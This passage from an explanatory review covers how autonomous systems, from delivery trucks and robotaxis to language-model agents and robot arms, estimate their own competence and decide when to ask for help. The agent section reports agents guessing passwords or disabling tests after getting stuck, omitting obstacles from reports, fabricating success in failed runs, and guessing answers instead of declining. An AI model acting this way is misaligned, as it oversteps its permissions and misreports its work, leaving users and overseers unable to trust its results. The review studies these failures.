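Solver quality matters because a truck on the road can't compute forever. Its planning program simulates possible sequences of moves, but only up to a certain number of steps ahead. The natural comparison is with the optimal plan, but if the truck had that plan, it would not need a quick one. Israelsen and colleagues therefore use a *trusted solver*, a slower program with more computing power:

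1. Before deployment, the trusted solver plans routes on many road maps (341 in their test), and simulations show the total reward of each plan.
2. Two neural networks learn to predict the mean and spread of these rewards from features of the task. Together they form a *surrogate model*, a cheap stand-in for the trusted solver.
3. On a new map, the truck simulates its own quick plan and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

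The comparison treats both sets of rewards as normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The Hellinger distance H is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 if they hardly overlap:

H² = 1 − √( 2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

Two plans with average rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no spread have an H close to 1, although a difference of one point is trivial if rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000. The researchers therefore multiply H by the square root of the ratio between the difference in means and the reward range. In this example, that factor is √(1/2,000), or about 0.02. The final score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the quick plan is as good as the trusted one, and lower scores mean it is worse.

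On a map with 13 intersections, plans that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead were about as good as the trusted solver, which looked 9 steps ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only plans that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. A planning depth that worked on the small map would therefore work badly on the large one. Looking one step ahead scored 0.83, better than looking 4 to 19 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that looking a moderate number of steps ahead made the truck hesitate and lose points for loitering.

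These two tests compared simulated rewards directly, without the surrogate. The tests with the surrogate varied how reliably the truck moved in the chosen direction on the small map, and the scores changed in plausible ways. None of these tests show how often a low score precedes a failed delivery. The score is also relative, so the truck can still lose the doughnuts when a quick plan matches the trusted one. But together with outcome assessment, the solver score helps find the cause of a poor forecast. In one example, outcome assessment was −1 on an easy map because the planning program had not finished its calculation, and without the solver score a dispatcher might have attributed the poor forecast to the roads.

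To assess model quality, the truck could record its trips and test how probable they are under its model. It can't do this before its first delivery in a new town because the test requires past trips. The surprise index, which Conlon and colleagues use to trigger a new forecast, is a version of this factor that works during a run. Past experience would add knowledge that the model lacks. For instance, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up long chases and wait in ambush, and another company's truck might discover this first.

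Alignment with the user's intent is the hardest factor to compute because there is no obvious standard to measure it against. A quick plan can be compared with a slower one, and a model with recorded trips, but the truck's only record of what the user wants is the task description being checked. Israelsen and colleagues divide the problem into correctness and coverage. *Correctness* is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would, and existing methods that infer preferences from behaviour could help test it. *Coverage* is whether the description includes everything the user cares about. If it omits damage to the doughnuts, no choice of rewards for speed and safety will protect them. The researchers know of no method for measuring coverage. Such a measure would also have to give the same score to all equally good descriptions of a task, of which there are infinitely many.

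### The operational design domain of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars already write down many of their assumptions in the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. J3016, the 2021 standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, lists limits on surroundings, location and time of day, and features of the road and traffic. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts these conditions into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). For the car trained on daylight drives, the domain might be dry, paved roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h.

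To stay inside its domain, a car has to turn each entry into something it can measure. It can identify the type of road from satellite positioning and a map, and tell whether it is light from a clock and cameras. Weather is harder to measure: a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour is precise, but the car may have only a windscreen sensor and blurred camera images to judge the rain by.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver, and sets out what they must do when they reach the limits of their operating conditions. They may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must recognise when it has to hand over control, and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing down in a "minimum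 risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as driving more slowly in poor visibility.

Under J3016, a Level 4 car can't depend on a person to take over. The system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside, although robotaxis can also ask remote staff for help.

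The boundary is easier to inspect than a learned estimate. A regulator can read it before the car is on the road, and a car that stops because of rain can report the reason. But the boundary gives only a yes or no. Light drizzle may put the car outside its domain on a trip it would have completed safely, while a low sun and a faded lane marking may cause it to fail on a dry road in daylight, even though every listed condition is met. A learned estimate could distinguish these cases if the car had enough experience of them. Both may miss worn brakes, since a domain made up of roads, weather and traffic does not include the state of the car. The car would need a separate checker that compares how hard it brakes with how quickly it slows down.

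## Whether language-model agents can judge their own competence

Engineers had to build every estimator described so far using sensor readings, simulations or past runs. A user can ask a language model directly, "How likely are you to fix this bug?", and get an answer such as "80%". This is most useful for *language-model agents*, which work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line.

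A language-model agent asked whether it can fix a bug may put its chance of success at 80%, but that figure is hard to interpret. The developers of a self-driving car know roughly which scenes its policy learned from, and they can record how it drives on each kind of road. People give an agent almost any task they can put into words, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks to compare a new one with. The 80% is also a product of training, like the rest of the model's text, and need not match the share of such bugs that the agent fixes. If training favoured confident-sounding answers, the figure may be too high.

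An agent that can judge a finished answer may not be able to predict before it starts whether it will succeed, or notice halfway through that it is failing. Researchers have to test these abilities separately because the agent has different information at each point.

### Ways to get an estimate

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on short questions. They tested whether a model could judge a finished answer by showing it its own answer and measuring the probability it gave to the word "true". To see whether it could predict its success before answering, they sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. This prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", partly generalized to new kinds of question but was less well calibrated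 on them.

The simplest method today is *stated confidence*, where the model writes its confidence as a number. This method can be used even when the developer keeps the model's internals secret.

Other methods use *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability p. A common summary of n tokens is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

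Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 1 if every token had a probability of 1. But these are probabilities of wordings, so perplexity can be high even when the model assigns a high probability to a single fact, because that probability is split among the many ways to express it.

*Agreement among samples* avoids some of this problem. The model answers the same question several times, and the matching answers are counted. If six of eight runs name the same person, the variation ratio is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, both measures wrongly indicate certainty.

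*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on questions that mostly take many web searches to answer. For the two models tested with all three methods, the average AUC for telling right final answers from wrong ones was 0.84 for stated confidence, 0.82 for one form of semantic entropy and 0.75 for perplexity at the last step. Stated confidence needed the least compute and did slightly better on average, although semantic entropy beat it on a set of expert-level exam questions.

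UQ-DAAAM, a system developed by MIT researchers, checks a robot's memory by comparing descriptions of the same object from different viewpoints, according to MIT News' *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* The paper, *Remember with Confidence*, explains that robots store descriptions written by a vision-language model and normally treat them as correct. UQ-DAAAM measures how much the descriptions of each object differ in meaning and tries to improve the uncertain ones. For example, if a robot has stored descriptions of the same object as a toolbox, a suitcase and a loudspeaker, it should not yet rely on any of them. Repeated answers about a single image might not reveal an error caused by a bad angle. Comparing descriptions from different images can, although it can't detect an error that the model makes from every angle.

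A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts success from a model's activations. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, before it wrote anything. The probes predicted this better than the model's stated confidence did. They also worked on other factual questions, but did poorly on mathematics. The *SAFE* classifier for robots uses the same idea. Using probes requires access to the model's internals and a set of past answers marked right or wrong.

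### Predicting success at coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success at 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then tested whether experience of failure helps. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one programming task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It could solve only half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were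 too high. Even after failing about half the time, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they had become more cautious and accepted fewer contracts. They had hardly improved at telling which tasks they could solve.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but only four of the ten were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also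 rose slowly on those they failed. Models trained to reason at length before answering were no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder problems. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In a variant of the second test, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

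| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

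All three models were slightly better at predicting success before starting than at judging the finished code, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence and leads it to give less weight to the problem's difficulty. Every Brier score was at least 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored.

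Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about equally for good and bad code. Platt scaling, which corrects estimates afterwards, worked much better for this model, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more when the code was wrong, so the estimates distinguished good code from bad more accurately. With only 100 problems, this difference could be due to chance. All three models now have successors, which may judge themselves better.

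### Noticing failure midway

Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimates fell further in runs that succeeded (by 46 percentage points) than in runs that failed (38 points), and the AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so the decline does not show that the model was noticing its mistakes.

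In the web-search study, none of the signals had an average AUC above 0.60 halfway through a run. The AUC for stated confidence was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way and reached 0.85 only at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to *path switching*. An agent looking for a person may first search for ambassadors, give up, and then search for the teachers of Nobel laureates. Its low confidence during the first search is weak evidence about whether the second will work. On one of the tests, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence became more informative after the last switch, but an agent can't know at the time that a switch is its last.

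Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fed features of an agent's whole run into a simple model and got better calibration and discrimination than earlier methods on eight tests. These features are useful for deciding whether to accept a run's result, but they can't be used to stop the run because they are only available once it ends.

A monitor may have a good AUC early in a run without being able to tell failing attempts from successful attempts of the same task. Suppose an agent fixes an easy bug in nine of ten attempts and a hard bug in one of ten. A monitor that estimates a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the easy bug and 10% for every attempt at the hard bug has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUC is 0.50, because it gives them all the same estimate.

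Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for this effect in 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. They trained outside monitors, one of them a small language model, to read the first part of each run, rather than asking the agents for estimates. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors could rank tasks by difficulty to some extent, but among attempts at the same task their AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, report that a similar monitor gave a useful warning at its first check. Such a warning could still mostly reflect the task's difficulty, which a user could estimate before paying for the run.

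Agents often keep working even when a failure should be easier to recognise. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software problems that the agents could not finish without outside help, for example because the folder with the code was read-only. In 98.6% of runs, the agent's tool calls produced enough evidence of this, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs reached the 80-step limit. In about 4% of runs, the agent tried something unsafe after it had this evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test.

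The researchers used fixed rules to decide when the evidence was sufficient, so these results don't show that the agents understood the evidence. But when Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. Many of the agents could evidently recognise that they were stuck, but kept going when they had no explicit way to hand over the problem. The tool also caused a few agents to give up on temporary faults that would have cleared after another try.

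An agent that recognises an obstacle may still not report it. In the same study, the handover form asked explicitly for the obstacle, and 99.7% of the messages fully described it, but 36% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who reads a report with such an omission would overestimate how much of the task the agent had finished. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

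*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that the fabrication typically began once they could no longer recover. An agent's claim that it has finished a task is therefore weak evidence that it has.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models decline to answer when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

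hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In late October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). The rate also depends on the effort setting, as Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort.

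The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 120 wrong and declines 80, while another answers 200 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 760. The first has a rate of 60% and the second a rate of 5%, but 87% of the answers the first model gives are correct, compared with 83% for the second.

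The actual results show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% it does not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to know few facts, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, but a model could reach zero by declining every question.

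The rate therefore measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a sincere mistake, or how often the model declines questions it could have answered. Models don't give probabilities on the test, so it can't measure calibration. Because its questions are about facts, it also doesn't show whether an agent can predict its success at a long task.

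Figures from different tests are not comparable even when both are called hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the same model at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of that improvement came from declining to answer more often instead of guessing.

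### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average if it names a date, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

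The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule under which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering, on average, only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular tests to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

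OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. Artificial Analysis's overall index of models partly matches the proposal, giving a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

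Wei Xing (2025) raises a commercial objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know, and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. This is consistent with the claim that grading rewards guessing, but it suggests that developers would have reasons to keep models guessing even if the tests changed.

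The rule also fails if the model can't estimate p, its chance of success. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment had the same structure, with a penalty of 1 for failure and therefore a threshold of 50%. The models responded sensibly to the penalty but still accepted too many contracts because they overestimated their chances. However, they had only read about the penalty in their instructions, and training under such a rule might also improve their estimates.

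Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried training of this kind on a small agent with seven billion parameters. At each step of a simulated household task, the agent stated its confidence c that the attempt would succeed. Once the outcome Y was known, each step earned a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is 20%, an agent that states 0.2 scores 0.84 on average, while one that states 0.9 scores only 0.35. An honest estimate gets the highest average score whether the chance of success is high or low.

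With variants of this reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But most of the gain in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant estimate of 5.7% would also have given a Brier score of about 0.054.

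Discrimination also improved, with the AUC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. The trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second set of text-based games, the first three steps of training did improve its ability to tell such attempts apart, but the AUC rose by only 0.07.

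## Acting on the estimate: when to proceed, stop or ask for help

Whether a 92% chance of success is good enough depends on how bad a failure would be and how much effort it would take to avoid one. A language-model agent that fails to fix a bug may waste an hour, while a car that misjudges a junction may injure someone. If a person is available to help, these two factors are enough for a simple rule about when to ask.

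### The cost rule

Let p be the chance of success, F the cost of a failure and H the cost of help, which includes the helper's time and the delay. Assume for now that success costs nothing and that the helper always succeeds. Then

expected cost of proceeding = (1 − p) · F

cost of asking = H

Proceeding is cheaper when (1 − p) · F is less than H, which means

p > 1 − H/F

Suppose asking for help carries a loss of 2 and a failure carries a loss of 50. A car should then drive on only if its chance of success is above 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. If it estimates the chance at 0.97 when the true chance is 0.92, it drives on with an expected loss of 0.08 × 50 = 4, which is 2 more than if it had asked. The opposite mistake adds only 0.5, because a car that estimates 0.92 when the true chance is 0.97 asks for help at a loss of 2, when driving on had an expected loss of 1.5.

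The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can leave an unclear character for a person to read, an choice called the *reject option*. In papers from 1957 and 1970, Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow assumed that the machine uses the true probabilities.

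A real system can only estimate its chance of success, and it is hard to test whether the true chance exceeds a threshold as close to 1 as 0.96. If a car succeeds in 97 of 100 test runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is 92 to 99%. With 970 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval is 95.7 to 97.9%, which still includes 0.96. Errors far from the threshold don't change the decision, because the car asks for help whether it estimates 0.3 or 0.6. A small error near 0.96 can matter more than a large one elsewhere, so average calibration error is a poor measure of how well the rule will work.

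Helpers also make mistakes. If a helper succeeds with probability q, the expected loss from asking is H + (1 − q) · F, and the threshold becomes q − H/F. If the helper succeeds 98% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.94.

### Planning over levels of autonomy

The rule covers a single decision with one kind of help. A delivery robot makes many decisions on each trip, and it can ask a person to approve an action, to watch, or to take over. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that plans its route and its use of human help together. It can carry out each action at one of four levels:

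- Level 0, no autonomy: a person carries out the action.
- Level 1, verified autonomy: the robot asks for approval first.
- Level 2, supervised autonomy: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- Level 3, unsupervised autonomy: the robot acts alone.

The planner combines three models. The *domain model* is a Markov decision process in which every action has a cost and the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest total cost. The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which of them the robot may use for each action in each state. The *human feedback model* contains the probability of each response (approval, disapproval, override or none), the cost to the person, and where the person would take the robot after an override. The robot must learn the response probabilities and the effects of an override from experience.

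The planner joins the models by adding a level to every state and action. For example, a state might be "at the blue door, last action at Level 1", and an action might be "open the door at Level 2". Let T(s′) be the probability that the robot's own action leads to state s′, τ(s′) the probability that a person's action does, and λ the probability of a response.

| Level | Probability of reaching s′ |
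|---|---|
| 0 | τ(s′) |
| 1 | λ(approval) · T(s′), plus λ(disapproval) if s′ is the present state |
| 2 | λ(no override) · T(s′) + λ(override) · τ(s′) |
| 3 | T(s′) |

Suppose the robot gets through a door in 90% of attempts and a person always succeeds. If the person approves 80% of requests at Level 1, the robot's probability of getting through is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the person overrides 30% of attempts at Level 2, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. The planner weighs this gain against the effort of having someone watch.

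Basich and colleagues define "competence" as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how the person actually responds. It therefore depends on the person as well as the robot. If the person wrongly believes that the robot can't open doors and always refuses to let it try, the robot's competence in this sense is low, even if it could open them well.

The robot starts with few permissions and has no data on levels it has never used. To collect that data, it may ask a person for permission to try a neighbouring level that looks more efficient, which the researchers call *gated exploration*. They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the most efficient level in every situation if each situation keeps recurring, the person's responses follow a stable pattern, and the person would permit each level on the way to the most efficient one.

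In a simulated test of the method, a delivery robot on a campus had to cross roads and open doors. Some crossings had better visibility than others, and the colour of a door meant different things in different buildings, but the robot could learn about these differences only from human feedback. At obstacles, it could initially use only Levels 0 and 1. The table shows the share of its actions at each level as it repeated the same delivery.

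| Delivery | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

By then, after about 275 human responses, the robot used the most efficient level in almost all the states it could still reach on this delivery. Across the whole campus, the figure stayed at about 90% because the robot had stopped visiting most places. When each delivery had a random start and destination, the campus-wide figure came close to 100% after about 450 deliveries and 375 responses.

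In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle, such as a parked car or a slow tractor, by moving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but once in the oncoming lane it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so the researchers let it act under supervision there. After fewer than 60 human responses, the car used the optimal level of autonomy in almost 90% of states. It also learned to pass the obstacle without supervision.

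These percentages measure how often the robot or car chose the most efficient level for a simulated supervisor, not how many accidents it avoided. A real supervisor might approve requests out of habit, and the car would learn from those approvals too. The car rarely or never visited the states it had not learned about, but on a real road these could include the most dangerous ones.

The robot also learns little from feedback that depends on a feature missing from its model. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* addresses this problem.

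### KnowNo and unclear instructions

A robot may be perfectly able to put a bowl in a microwave and still need help, because there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a system called KnowNo for such cases:

1. A language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
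2. The model assigns each letter a probability. Comparing single letters avoids penalising options that take more words to describe.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot uses that bowl without asking.

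The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 held-out scenarios in which they had labelled the correct option. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks. With a target of 85%, the correct option should remain on the list in at least 85% of new scenarios, if these resemble the held-out ones. For multi-step tasks, they set the threshold using the lowest probability that the correct option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

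The experiments compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's raw probabilities, starting with the most probable option, until the total passes a set level. The level was chosen so that both methods would produce correct plans about equally often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences. In another, a mobile robot followed ambiguous instructions in an office kitchen.

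| Test and target | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Raw probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Raw probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo needed less help to produce plans of the same quality. But in the sorting test, the robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, so a person had to be available nearly all the time.

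In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the 85% target, but its task completion rate fell short because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the scene description is accurate, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers correctly. A competence estimate for the whole task would have to include these sources of failure.

With a worse language model, KnowNo asked for help more often rather than making more wrong plans. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the answer options labelled D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of them.

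KnowNo users choose a success rate instead of stating costs, so the threshold is the same whether the mistake would be placing a block on the wrong side of a bowl or putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Under the cost rule, the robot would need to be much more certain before using the microwave.

### A robot that stops and learns from unfamiliar cases

Ren and colleagues planned to extend their method to the policy that controls the robot's movements. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have since worked on this part. Their robot stops when it is unsure and waits for a person, according to the university announcement *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, November 2026). A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the team retrains the policy on these cases. Ralf Römer, who co-leads the project, says this reduces training by up to 20%.

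The announcement appears to combine two papers. WATTBA's *Robot van TU München stopt bij twijfel en leert nieuwe taken* (2026) calls the system CLARE, but the CLARE paper is about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) describe the method for measuring uncertainty and choosing cases for retraining in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*.

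The policies in that paper turn random numbers into a movement in ten small steps. At each step, a network calculates how to change the numbers. The researchers train two copies of the policy on the same data in a different order and compare their calculated changes, v₁ and v₂:

uncertainty = average of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. The weight on disagreement grows as the movement takes shape, from about 0.11 at s = 0.1 to 9 at s = 0.9.

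To decide what to retrain, the researchers calculate this score for photographs of possible starting scenes. They pick tasks at random, because always choosing the most uncertain scene across all tasks would use too many demonstrations on a few odd cases. A task's probability of being picked is proportional to its average score U raised to a power τ. If two tasks have scores of 1 and 3, the more uncertain one gets 75% of the demonstrations with τ = 1 and 90% with τ = 2. A person then demonstrates the chosen task from its most uncertain starting scene.

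In simulation, this took at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. On three tasks with a real robot arm, including stacking bowls, the alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach the same success rates, if they reached them at all. The 20% in the announcement probably refers to such savings. The real arm was still far from reliable after 150 demonstrations. Its average success was 47%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

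Römer and colleagues separately tested the same score as an alarm during a run. They set the threshold from 10 or 20 successful runs per task and put unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background of the real tasks. Balanced accuracy averaged 72% across simulated and real tests, 8 percentage points above the best alternative. The alarm did not go off in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the noise-based novelty score that Xu and colleagues favour. With balanced accuracy at 72%, which implies that the alarm caught only about 63% of failures, a robot relying on it would continue in more than a third of the runs it should have stopped.

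The alarm, which runs two copies of the policy, also added 89 milliseconds to each calculation, making it about 50% longer than with the policy alone. A faster version replaces the second copy with a slightly altered version of the first. On the real tasks, it added 29 milliseconds and lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 68%.

Retraining can damage skills that the robot already has. The uncertainty paper guards against this by mixing old recordings with the new demonstrations. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no old recordings. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds small *adapters*, extra pieces of network that hold the new skill and enlarge the network by about 2% per task. An autoencoder for each task reconstructs the network's internal features, and the robot uses the adapter whose autoencoder has the smallest error. This method always selects an adapter,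 even when none suits the situation, so the robot still needs a separate rule for when to stop.

### When many systems ask at once

A robot arm that stops above a table usually does no harm, and in a laboratory someone is there to help. A car waiting for help on a public road can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. If waiting adds 10 to the penalty of 2 for asking for help, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.96 to 1 − 12/50 = 0.76. A car with a true 0.92 chance of success should then drive on, although it should ask for help if the answer would be immediate.

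The wait for help depends on how many other cars need it at the same time. Suppose ten helpers take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. If ten requests arrive each minute at random times, few cars wait long. If 300 requests arrive at once, the last is answered after 15 minutes.

Something like this happened to the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

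Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that this was the safest choice, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but it sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo does not report how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so readers cannot tell from its account how many more remote workers would have been enough.

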